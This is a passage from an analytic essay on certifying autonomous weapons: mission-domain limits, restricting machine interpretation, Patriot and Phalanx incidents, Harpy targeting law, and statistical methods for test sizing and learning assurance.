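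Testers also have to divide continuous quantities into steps. If they test at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres, they will miss a fault at 1,400 metres, where the camera changes lenses. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes methods that use expert knowledge to pick the factors that matter, but these help only as far as the experts choose correctly. The 2021 review says that combinatorial testing may keep the number of tests feasible with certain guarantees of coverage, but that because perception is brittle, it is difficult to argue from sampled scenarios that the tests have covered a domain sufficiently. A certifier can reasonably use two-way or three-way coverage to find gaps in a test plan, but even 100 per cent two-way coverage does not show that the system works throughout its domain.

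### How limits reduce exposure

Limits on the mission also reduce the number of protected objects that the weapon meets. If it meets $n$ of them, and each encounter independently carries a chance $p$ of a false engagement, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np \quad \text{when } np \text{ is small.}$$

Suppose the port grounds its own flights and warns off other traffic, so that an average of 0.2 stray civilian aircraft enter the zone per hour. A 30-minute mission then encounters 0.1 of them on average. If the chance of a false engagement is 1 in 1,000 per encounter, the risk for the mission is about 1 in 10,000. If the port stays open and the gun stays on for a whole day, it might encounter 20 aircraft, the number used earlier for a busy harbour. The risk is then 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent, which is 200 times as high with the same software.

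The half-hour limit on authorisation reduces the risk only if someone lets the authorisation lapse when there is no threat, or checks the expected air traffic before renewing it. Air traffic over a harbour is much easier to predict for the next 30 minutes than for the next 24 hours. If an operator renews the authorisation 48 times a day out of habit, the gun is on all day and meets 4.8 stray aircraft a day even in the closed port. Over a year, the chance of at least one false engagement is then about 83 per cent.

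The calculation also assumes that the chance per encounter stays the same, which is doubtful. Low sun on a dirty lens could raise it for every aircraft that evening. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an estimate from tests and applies only inside the domain.

In the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in a theatre with about 60 Patriot air defence units. Defense Science Board (2005), a report from a Pentagon advisory body, estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, enough exposure for even very unlikely failures to lead to a shoot-down. Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members.

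The Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles in that war. Hawley, of the US Army Research Laboratory, put the two wrong firings at 18 per cent of all engagements, which matches two out of eleven. If there were two million observations, the same two firings amount to an error rate of one in a million. A certifier who saw only the one-in-a-million figure would badly misjudge the weapon.

The Defense Science Board also found a mismatch between the system and the mission. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and its operators had learned to trust the software. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. The board's remedies included more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor where the system may not fire limits the mission domain and reduces exposure without any improvement in recognition.

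### Ship defences

Navies have used autonomous weapons in narrow domains for decades. The U.S. Navy says Phalanx can carry out every step by itself, from searching for a target to assessing the kill. It targets missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. NAVSEA, the navy's engineering command, says such weapons respond faster than people can when a threat is seconds from impact.

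Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes how operators restrict Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, Goalkeeper, by setting minimum and maximum values for features such as the target's speed and angle of approach. The weapons engage anything within those limits, including friendly objects.

This has worked reasonably well, partly because of the weapon's purpose. Very few civilian objects fly at a warship at several hundred metres a second, so a minimum speed alone excludes yachts, birds and most aircraft. The same was true of CAPTOR, a US mine that sat on the deep sea floor and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, calls the risk from CAPTOR extremely low. There were no civilian objects at that depth,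 the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

The harbour system cannot identify its targets by speed alone, because they fly at 25 metres a second and so do many other things near a port. Phalanx has also moved towards slower targets. Its current version has an added camera and can also engage helicopters, small fast boats and uncrewed aircraft. The record of the older, narrower use is therefore only weak evidence about these newer uses.

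Keeping a weapon within a narrow domain also depends on the people who operate it. In 1996 the Phalanx on the Japanese warship Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 that was towing a target in an exercise. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts that investigators at first suspected a mechanical fault and later found human error. According to National Security Journal, a review board concluded that the gun was in manual control and that an officer ordered it to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's range. Both crew members ejected and survived. The accident is weak evidence about the automatic mode, but a software lock that blocked firing based on the aircraft's position might have prevented it.

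### Bounded autonomy and its critics

Schraagen wants to apply this thinking to weapons generally. He borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that human rationality is always bounded, and claims that machines likewise have only "bounded autonomy". People set the limits within which the machine acts, and in his view these limits make meaningful human control possible.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a set of if-then rules. The "if" part states the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part sets how much control people must have. By default, a person chooses every target. States could agree exceptions, for example for weapons such as Phalanx that defend occupied sites, where an operator with a veto might be enough. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would count against an exception.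 The harbour gun might qualify because it defends a working port, although a sceptic could object to its learned perception component.

All of this assumes that the people who set the limits have some influence over what happens inside them, but in war an enemy has influence too. An attacker who knows the harbour domain can attack in haze, after dark, from behind a ferry or with a four-rotor aircraft, and the gun will not fire. Keeping the limits secret would help, but civilians have to know where and when to stay away, and the attacker can read the same warnings.

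Communications are a particular problem because an enemy can jam the link between the gun and its operator. If the gun holds fire whenever it loses the link, a jammer can disable it, but if it carries on, the operator can no longer control it. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that where jamming is possible, the weapon needs a fail-safe mechanism and tighter limits on things like target type. For the harbour, that means either accepting that a jammer can disable the gun or approving a much narrower set of targets for when the link is down.

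Civilians can also turn up where planners expected none. Boulanin and colleagues describe how militaries use radio warnings and exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and fences and signs on land. Such measures failed to protect civilians from landmines, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Boulanin and colleagues also stress that controlling the environment does not relieve anyone of the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. The crew of a fishing boat with a broken radio may never hear the warning. A hobbyist's model aeroplane with a wingspan of 2.5 metres fits the harbour's target type, so a system that recognises it correctly will shoot it down.

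Mission limits are hardest to set for loitering weapons, because hours can pass between activation and attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines one that searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks for 24 hours. It might find a tank in an empty field or on a street full of people. The harbour gun's zone covers about one square mile for half an hour. Multiplying area by time gives 2,400 square-mile-hours for the loitering weapon and 0.5 for the harbour gun, a ratio of 4,800 to 1. The difference in exposure is smaller, because the loitering weapon cannot watch its whole area at once, but it is still very large.

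A longer mission can also require a larger search area, which in turn takes longer to search. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large.

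### What narrower limits buy and cost

Commanders can narrow the domain to regain some of the control they lose. Trumbull gives the example of an imaginary weapon that recognises armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. If it came across seven buses before it found an armoured vehicle, it would more likely than not attack one of them. He would send it only at night, keep it at least 500 feet away from schools, where the buses are parked, and give it a smaller warhead in towns. The weapon should then meet hardly any buses, and those it meets should be empty, even though its recognition software is no better. This depends on the commander being right about where the buses are and whether they are empty. In a war, someone may be using them at night to evacuate a village.

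Tighter limits on the mission make a weapon less useful militarily. The US developed a small loitering weapon called LOCAAS to find missile launchers that hid, fired and moved on. According to CNAS, it could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles, and its tests were successful. The Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A much smaller search area would have reduced that risk but defeated the weapon's purpose, since nobody knew where the launchers were. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy a new weakness to exploit.

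Work also argues that requiring live supervision in every case could push commanders back to unguided weapons that do more damage. One US bomb releases 40 submunitions that each pick a vehicle within seconds, so checking every attack would take 40 operators. This is a fair argument against universal supervision, but without supervision the limits set before release matter more, because nobody can correct them afterwards.

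In the harbour, the limits mainly reduce the hours when the gun can be used. If darkness, haze and ferry traffic leave it available for eight hours a day, the port needs another defence for the other sixteen. The port could use the gun for longer by stopping the ferries, or by paying for enough tests in haze and darkness to extend the domain to those conditions.

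## Restricting what the machine may interpret

Even in a small mission domain, the harbour system has to interpret its sensor data and its orders. A certifier can restrict both kinds of interpretation, and the two restrictions together are called limited interpretation. When the system interprets sensor data, it may match an object to a target profile, but it may not judge what anyone intends, whether a person is a combatant or has surrendered, or whether an attack would be proportionate. When it interprets its orders, it may not change its own targets, rules or mission.

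### Matching a profile

The harbour's permitted target is a fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of 2 to 4 metres. To make this description a usable profile, engineers have to specify how the system measures each feature. It calculates wingspan from the angle between the wingtips, measured by the camera, and the distance, measured by the radar. At 1,500 metres, a camera error of 0.1 milliradians changes the calculated wingspan by 15 centimetres, so a 1.9-metre wing may pass as a 2-metre one.

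The viewing angle can cause a much larger error. A piloted light aircraft might have a 10-metre wingspan. Seen from 75 degrees off its nose, the span appears to be only 10 × cos 75° ≈ 2.6 metres, which is within the limits. The profile therefore needs a correction for the aircraft's heading, or another feature such as body length. Engineers can find this sort of mistake with simple geometry and a few test flights.

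| What the system may report | What it may not conclude | Who makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wingspan, speed, heading and position | That the aircraft is about to attack | The commander, when deciding which aircraft count as targets |
| No reply to an identification query | That the aircraft is hostile | The commander or the operator |
| A ferry is in the zone | That harm to its passengers would be acceptable | The commander; the gun holds fire meanwhile |
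| A boat has stopped | That its crew is surrendering | Nobody needs to, because boats are never targets |

### Keeping to the orders

The *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), by the French defence minister's advisory Defense Ethics Committee, sets out the restriction on orders in some detail. The committee rejects fully autonomous weapons, which can change their own rules of operation, particularly those about what to engage, and can act without any assessment of the situation by human commanders. Under certain conditions, it accepts partially autonomous weapons, which can identify, classify and engage targets, but only within limits that commanders have set on time, space and other factors.

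The harbour system is an autonomous weapon under the US directive but only a partially autonomous one in French terms, so France's rejection of full autonomy would not rule it out. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the committee, explains the distinction in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* and writes that several existing weapons could count as partially autonomous, including the Harop and Kargu-2 loitering munitions.

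Under the committee's guidelines, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress. In an emergency, the commanders must be alerted and must explicitly approve any new framework. A weapon also needs their approval to give another weapon a mission that departs from the framework. The committee would keep machine learning offline, so that people control the data and the changes.

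Suppose the harbour's attackers switch to four-rotor aircraft. Software that could revise its own rules might add this type to its target list after the first hit on the quay, and would then shoot down the port's crane-inspection aircraft, which also have four rotors. Under the French guidelines, the software could only alert the operator and wait for approval. If approval took five minutes, three more aircraft could arrive one after another, since each takes 80 seconds to fly from the breakwater to the quay.

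The committee rejects full autonomy partly because it would break the chain of command, conflict with a French constitutional principle about control of the armed forces, and violate military ethics, which include honour, dignity and the controlled use of force. Test results could not answer these objections. The committee's remaining reason, that nobody could be sure such weapons would comply with international humanitarian law, is closer to a certifier's work. As an example of what is hard to program, the committee describes a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and childlike features. Soldiers do not always resolve such cases the same way, so it is hard to see what an engineer would write in the specification.

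The committee also insists that technical and organisational safeguards support the distinction, so that it does not depend only on people using the weapon properly. This is sensible, because if a weapon is able to rewrite its target list and only its manual forbids this, changing one setting could make it fully autonomous. In the harbour, engineers could keep the target list in memory that the decision component can read but not alter. The committee also suggests a device for aborting a mission and confirming orders by two different means. A certifier can inspect and test all of these safeguards.

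Jeangène Vilmer discusses the objection that France has rejected something nobody wants while legitimising the weapons that militaries are actually considering. He accepts the concern as valid but says the committee wanted to make the debate more rigorous, and that partially autonomous weapons can still be ethically problematic. His reply is fair, but the distinction excludes very little. A weapon that searches a town for a day can be partially autonomous if it keeps to its framework, so the acceptable cases depend on what the framework contains. The committee also concedes that commanders might, in exceptional cases, find it acceptable for a system to override its specifications. A certifier would have trouble with this exception because any override built into the software also needs testing.

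### Why restricted systems are easier to verify

Limiting what the system may infer reduces the number of classes. The harbour tests used five types of object, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to mistake one type for another. If the system also had to label every type except the gull as hostile, neutral or surrendering, there would be 13 classes and 13 × 12 = 156 possible mistakes. Testers would need examples of every class, including scarce ones such as surrendering helicopters.

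The testers also need to know the right answer. They can measure a wing with a tape and track the aircraft with a satellite-navigation recorder. To judge intent, they might ask two experienced officers to label 100 recorded approaches as hostile or not. If the officers disagree on 20 of them, one officer must be wrong each time, so at least 20 of their 200 labels, or 10 per cent, are wrong. Even a perfect system would then appear to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time when measured against such labels, and the test could not establish an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The testers could instead stage attacks and would then know the pilot's instructions, but it is doubtful that a staged attack looks enough like a real one.

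Proportionality is harder still, because it requires someone to compare expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Two conscientious commanders can disagree about the same attack, and no later measurement will show which was right, so engineers have no requirement to verify the system against.

The restriction on orders has a similar benefit. If the software can switch ten of its own rules on or off, it can operate under 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of rules. Repeating the 230 clean encounters from the earlier example for each set would take 235,520 trials. If only commanders can change the rules, testers can concentrate on the sets that commanders intend to use. They must still show that the software never changes the rules itself, which mathematical methods can sometimes prove.

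"Fixed-wing aircraft" is therefore a much easier class to test than "hostile aircraft", but the network still has to recognise such aircraft without a detailed requirement.

### What explanations can add to certification

Limited interpretation is different from interpretability, which is how well people can understand the way a model produces its outputs. A network can be impossible to understand even if it is permitted only two labels, and designers could allow a simple, well-understood model to judge intent.

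Explanation methods are meant to give people some of this understanding. One common kind produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the output. If all the harbour's training photographs of targets were taken over open water, the network may have learned to recognise glints on the waves. A heat map with bright patches below the aircraft could alert the developers to this. But heat maps can be ambiguous, because a bright patch over a wing does not show whether the network used the wing's shape or its texture.

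Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, asked 15 experts whether explainable AI (XAI) methods could help certifiers. The interviewees had successfully used these methods to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data better. But different methods can give different explanations of the same output, and some give different results when repeated. Almost all the interviewees doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies.

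They disagreed about how much explanation methods matter for certification. Some expected the methods to have only a minor influence. Others, especially those who had used them successfully, wanted to include them as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Nobody seems to have regarded them as an assurance of safety.

Two of the experts said that certifiers have so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standards, and have assumed that the evidence is correct. But an explanation can be wrong even when nobody means to deceive, and a dishonest manufacturer can produce almost any explanation it likes. Another interviewee pointed out that testers of ordinary software often test one case in place of many similar ones. To check the gun's range limit, for example, they can test at 1,999 and 2,001 metres and be fairly confident about the distances on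 either side. They can't do this with images, because nobody knows which images the network treats as similar.

The study was small, covered German-speaking countries, and drew its participants from its authors' networks. Its interviews took place in early 2024, and newer methods may do better. Still, a certifier should probably use explanations to look for faults and should not count clean heat maps as a substitute for tests, because a network that used the right pixels in 500 images might not do so in the next one.

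### Patriot and friendly aircraft

A system can use only measurable features and still attack its own side. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017). Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

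According to MIT Technology Review, the system sends coded queries to friendly aircraft to identify them. Labelling an object "hostile" because it didn't reply is an inference from a measurement, and often a bad one, because the transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code. If one in 1,000 of the coalition's 41,000 flights had failed to answer, 41 friendly flights would have been silent. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so 41 of the 50 silent objects, or 82 per cent, would have been friendly.

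Adding features helps only if they exclude friendly aircraft. Suppose the profile for a missile that attacks radars requires a speed above 200 metres a second, a descent towards the radar and no reply to the query. A fighter returning to an airbase beside the radar with a broken transponder could fit all three. Raising the minimum speed to 600 metres a second would probably exclude the fighter, but it would also exclude any slower missile. Designers have to accept one of these errors or find a better feature.

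It is unclear how much the breadth of the criteria contributed to the real shoot-downs. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board's findings included Patriot's largely automatic operation, poorly performing identification systems, and troops' inability to combine data from the Patriot radar with data from other sensors. If another radar has followed an aircraft since it took off from a friendly base, that record could prevent a shoot-down. Limited interpretation restricts the conclusions a machine may draw, and it would be a mistake to restrict the data as well.

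The board wanted more operator control, but according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators' training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had deteriorated. Leaving a judgement to people works only if they have the training and information to make it. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

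### Harpy and the people beside the radar

The Israeli Harpy has a much narrower target profile. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how it flies to a set area and circles while searching for radar emissions. The Harpy compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air defence radars and dives at the emitting radar if it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon aborts the attack.

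This is close to ideal for verification because the library is fixed before launch, and testers can play recorded signals to the weapon and count the errors. Sari also notes that Harpy recognises its targets by the feature that makes them targets, which is that they are enemy air defence radars. He contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that learns what its targets look like. Such a weapon relies on visual proxies for the legally relevant features. A network trained to recognise missile launchers by their shape might also classify a lorry with a crane on its back as a launcher.

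But a sensor that only listens for radar cannot detect people. Suppose two identical radars are transmitting, one in an empty field and the other beside a busy market. The weapon receives the same signal from both and would attack either one. It would score 100 per cent in a recognition test, because both targets are enemy radars. Attacking the radar beside the market might still be unlawful, and no improvement to the signal library would prevent that attack.

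### Supplying the judgement beforehand

Under Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target. With Harpy, people complete the legal classification before launch by deciding that enemy air defence radars are military objectives, and the weapon carries out much of the other three tasks.

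Sari argues that people therefore cannot complete the duty when they activate the weapon. The duty concerns a particular object, and a person can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Proportionality has the same problem, because nobody can estimate the harm to bystanders without knowing which target the weapon will attack and what is around it.

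As Sari presents it, the ICRC replies that people must make the legal judgements when they activate the weapon, by assessing every strike it could make anywhere in its area and at any time during its mission. The ICRC wants limits on targets, area and duration largely for this reason. Sari counters that there is no particular object to assess at that point. He argues that if the law reserved every legal assessment to humans, no autonomous weapon could comply, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most states accept. In his view, a machine may perform parts of the duty if it performs them well enough.

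Sari's argument is persuasive about matching an object to a profile, which machines can do and testers can measure. It gives much less support to automating proportionality, and he acknowledges that current AI lacks the necessary judgement. Limited interpretation, in which the machine does the matching and people make the contextual judgements beforehand, is a reasonable compromise. This can work if the same judgement holds for every strike the weapon could make. A commander who has closed the harbour and cleared the water can reasonably decide that falling wreckage will endanger nobody for the next 30 minutes, whichever aircraft the gun hits.

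The approach fails when the answer depends on facts that may change after activation and that the weapon cannot detect. Harpy can search for two and a half hours, according to a Brookings article that Sari cites. In that time, a crew could drive a mobile radar from a field to the edge of a market. Even if nothing moves, a single judgement may not cover every possible site. If the commander knows that nine sites are in open country and one is beside a block of flats, the commander has to exclude the one beside the flats from the search area or choose another weapon.

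Engineers could also add a camera and program the weapon to break off the attack if it detects anyone within, say, 100 metres of the radar. The weapon would still be measuring a distance rather than judging proportionality, and testers could check how often it failed to detect someone. It would not detect people indoors, so the commander would still need to know about the flats. Sari thinks such a rule would be less technically demanding than automating the legal judgement but would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. Avoiding all damage to civilian property is also harder than avoiding harm to people.

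The weapon could instead send its sensor data to an operator to decide, but this slows the attack and requires a working link. Sari argues that, other things being equal, the law requires human involvement where it is feasible and people can verify a target more reliably than the machine. The harbour operator has 16 seconds before the first shot, which may be enough to recognise the inspection aircraft but probably not to assess a crowded quay.

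Surrender is the clearest case in which advance judgement fails, because it depends on what people do after the weapon is active. A commander who sends a loitering weapon after tanks cannot know whether a crew will climb out with their hands up an hour later. If the weapon is not permitted to identify surrender and nobody is watching, it will attack them. The commander therefore needs either an operator who can see the crew and stop the attack, or a mission restricted to targets with nobody on board.

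## Measuring how reliably the system recognises targets

Once the harbour system only has to match objects to a target profile, the certifier needs to know how often it gets the match wrong. The authority should set the required error rates first, because they determine how much data the testers must collect.

### Setting the required error rates

The authority needs one limit for missed targets and a separate limit for each kind of object that the system must not mistake for a target. In the harbour, it might let the system miss 1 in 20 attacking aircraft and mistake 1 in 50 gulls for targets, but only 1 in 1,000 crewed aircraft.

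Civil aviation bases such limits on the harm a failure could do. *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2020) explains that the probability of a failure must be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour if it could cause a crash, and below 10⁻⁷ if it could cause serious or fatal injuries. Its example is a vision system that guides an aircraft along a taxiway, where an undetected position error could injure people. The limit for the whole function is therefore 10⁻⁷, but each of its two vision components is allowed 10⁻⁴, provided that no single cause can make both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of both in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the limit.

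The limits for a weapon also have to take account of how rare targets are. Suppose 10,000 objects pass through the harbour's airspace in a season and 10 of them are hostile aircraft. The system detects 99 per cent of the hostile aircraft and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of everything else. On average, that gives 9.9 correct alarms and 99.9 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct is

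$$\frac{9.9}{9.9+99.9} \approx 9\%.$$

An operator told only that the system was 99 per cent accurate would probably expect nearly every alarm to be real. For 90 per cent of the alarms to be correct, the 9,990 harmless objects could cause only 1.1 false alarms, or about one per 9,100 objects. Detecting every target would add only 0.1 correct alarms. Clearing the airspace would help much more. If the port kept out all but 90 of the harmless objects, the same system would raise 0.9 false alarms, and 92 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

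Testers should test many aircraft of every kind, then combine the measured rates with an estimate of the natural mix of traffic. If the test sample copied that mix, they would measure the detection rate on only ten hostile aircraft.

### Documenting the data

The training images partly define what the network treats as a target, so the certifier has to inspect them as well as the results. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), which certifies civil aircraft, has published questions that regulators could ask applicants, including how a developer selected, labelled and protected its datasets, and whether they are representative.

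A useful record for each harbour image would give the date, the sensor, the weather, the range, the individual aircraft and the person who labelled it. The certifier could then check whether the data are complete (they cover the whole mission domain) and representative (their proportions resemble those in the harbour). EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project on approving machine learning, covers methods for both checks and for handling rare "corner cases".

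A dataset can look complete and still have a serious gap. The harbour collection might contain 120 images of fixed-wing aircraft in haze at dusk, with the record showing that they all come from one flight by one aircraft. Weapons developers are especially likely to have this problem. A carmaker can photograph thousands of pedestrians, but the harbour's developers may have a single captured attacker and a few replicas. Somebody then has to show that the replicas appear the same as the original on the system's camera and radar.

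### Separating the test data and finding the right answer

Developers must keep test data out of training. Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not apply to weapons, but it relies on the same principle when it describes testing data as data for an independent evaluation.

Developers can easily break this rule by accident. If they shuffle all their images and set aside a fifth for testing, most test images will have near-copies in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier on the same flight. The network can then score well by memorising that flight. The developers should therefore set aside all the images from particular flights, and preferably from particular days and aircraft.

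A test set also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose they build 20 versions of the network, each with a true error rate of 1 in 100, and try each one on 299 test encounters. A single version has about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors. If the versions err independently, the chance that at least one makes no errors is 64 per cent, and the developers will naturally submit that one. The certifier therefore needs a test set that the developers have never seen.

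The testers also need to know what each object really was. They can log every flight of their own aircraft, but people have to label a gull from pictures. If those people work from the same blurred image as the network, they may make the same mistake, so a second, sharper camera would help.

Wrong labels limit what a test can show. In a test of 2,995 encounters with 0.2 per cent of the labels wrong, a perfect system would appear to make about six errors. Testers should re-examine the apparent errors, but they should also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes, because a wrong label can make a real error look like a success.

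### Learning assurance in civil aviation

Civil aviation has turned many of these checks into a formal process called learning assurance. Boniol and colleagues consider it difficult to trace code to requirements in the usual way for a neural network. They also point out that an overexposed image may be enough to make a vision system fail, even without a broken part or a software bug. Learning assurance therefore covers the data and the training as well as the finished software.

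Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learned component, so the result looks like a W. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, describes the steps:

1. Developers set the requirements, then check the quality, amount and representativeness of the data.
2. They train the model, verify the training process and measure the model's performance on unseen data.
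3. They put the model on the real hardware, which has limited memory and speed, and verify that it has kept the same properties.
4. They verify that the data were complete, independent and properly managed throughout, and that the system meets the original requirements.

The third step matters because engineers often round a network's parameters to make it run faster. In the harbour, rounding could lower an aircraft's score from 0.951 to 0.948, and the system would then ignore an attacker that it recognised in the laboratory.

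EASA's *Concept Paper* (second issue, 2024) connects these measurements to the safety assessment. Developers list the ways the component can fail and convert its test results into conservative estimates of the probability of each failure. They also add a margin for the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rate on their data and the rate expected in operation. If the harbour network is wrong on 0.4 per cent of the development data and the gap could be as large as 0.3 percentage points, developers have to assume an error rate of 0.7 per cent in the safety assessment.

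EASA warns that these figures are averages. If a tenth of the data comes from dusk, an average error of 0.7 per cent could mean 0.1 per cent in daylight and 6.1 per cent at dusk, so developers also have to look for the parts of the domain where errors cluster.

The guidance acknowledges that it is still hard to relate machine-learning results to the probabilities in a safety analysis. Citing limited experience, EASA said it would at first reject learned components at levels A and B, the two most critical of the five assurance levels for aircraft software. Boniol and colleagues put the taxiway system at level B because its failure could injure people. A network that helps decide what a gun fires at is surely no less critical, so under the 2024 guidance EASA would have refused a civil component with comparable stakes.

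The framework was still unfinished in late 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal is due to follow. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to operations with no human present. Consultation on the draft ran until 12 August.

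The matching industry standard is late. The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been developing it as ARP6983 and ED-324 through a joint committee formed in 2019. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target at that time. In late October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft and gave a new target of 31 December. A weapons certifier can already borrow the steps but has no finished standard to cite, and the draft is for civil aircraft.

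### Counting the trials

If the testers see no errors at all and want 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below $p$, the formula for clean encounters given earlier becomes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which is roughly $3/p$. The last column of the table assumes that a test range can manage 20 trials a day, every day of the year.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed | For all 180 harbour conditions | Time at 20 trials a day |
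|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 53,820 | 7 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 539,100 | 74 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,392,080 | 739 years |

The 180 conditions are the combinations of weather, light, object type and range from the mission domain. Spreading 299 trials over all of them would support a claim only about the average error rate. Suppose the system always mistakes a distant helicopter in haze at dusk for a target and makes no other errors. If the conditions are equally common, its average error rate is 1 in 180, which meets a limit of 1 in 100.

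Even 53,820 error-free trials would not give 95 per cent confidence in all 180 conditions at once, because the claim for each condition has its own 5 per cent risk of being wrong. Dividing a total risk of 5 per cent among the conditions raises the requirement to 815 error-free trials in each, or 146,700 altogether.

Good systems can also fail zero-error tests. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 200, half the limit in the first row, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. One with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 74 per cent of the time, but would probably still fail in about 47 of the 180 conditions. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test. A run of 473 trials with at most one error, or 628 with at most two, supports the same claim as 299 with none. They have to choose the plan in advance. If they retrain the network after an error, they can't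 count the earlier successes, because those belong to a different version.

When there are errors, the report should give a range as well as a rate. In the test described earlier, the harbour system missed 10 of 200 uncrewed aircraft, a rate of 5 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.4 to 9 per cent. In the version where it mistook 8 of 50 crewed aircraft for targets, the interval is about 7 to 29 per cent. Even if it had made no mistakes with those 50, the testers could have claimed only that its error rate was below about 1 in 17.

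### Frames are not trials

These calculations assume independent trials, and camera footage makes it easy to overcount them. An aircraft that takes 68 seconds to cross the zone appears in 2,040 frames at 30 frames a second, so fifteen flights produce 30,600. If the network labels every frame correctly, a developer might claim to have satisfied the bottom row of the table.

But consecutive frames show the same aircraft against the same sky through the same dirty lens. If the network gets one frame right, it will very likely get the next one right too, so the second frame adds almost no information. If each flight counts as one trial, the fifteen flights without errors support only the claim that the error rate is below 18 per cent.

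A common correction estimates how many independent trials a flight of $m$ frames is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in frames from the same flight. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 2,040 frames are worth about 10 trials, and if it is 0.5, they are worth about 2. More footage of the same flight would hardly help, because the number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

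The flights may not be independent either, for example if one pilot flies one aircraft back and forth all afternoon. Varying the aircraft, pilot, route and day makes each flight provide more information. The extra frames are still useful for diagnosis, since they show at what distance or angle the network's classification changes.

### Simulation and its validation

Simulation can test the network on a million images of a helicopter in haze at dusk, without the cost of live trials or the wait for the right weather. Programmers designed the haze in those images, so the results apply to the harbour only if real haze affects the real camera in the same way.

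Testers can check the simulator by flying a real aircraft, recreating the flight in simulation and comparing the network's outputs. If the outputs agree on all of 100 flights, they could still disagree on up to 3 per cent of flights in general, at 95 per cent confidence. A million error-free simulated flights would therefore not by themselves support a claim of an error rate much below 3 per cent, because the simulator could be wrong on the very flights where the network would fail. Paired flights in daylight also give no reason to trust the simulator at dusk.

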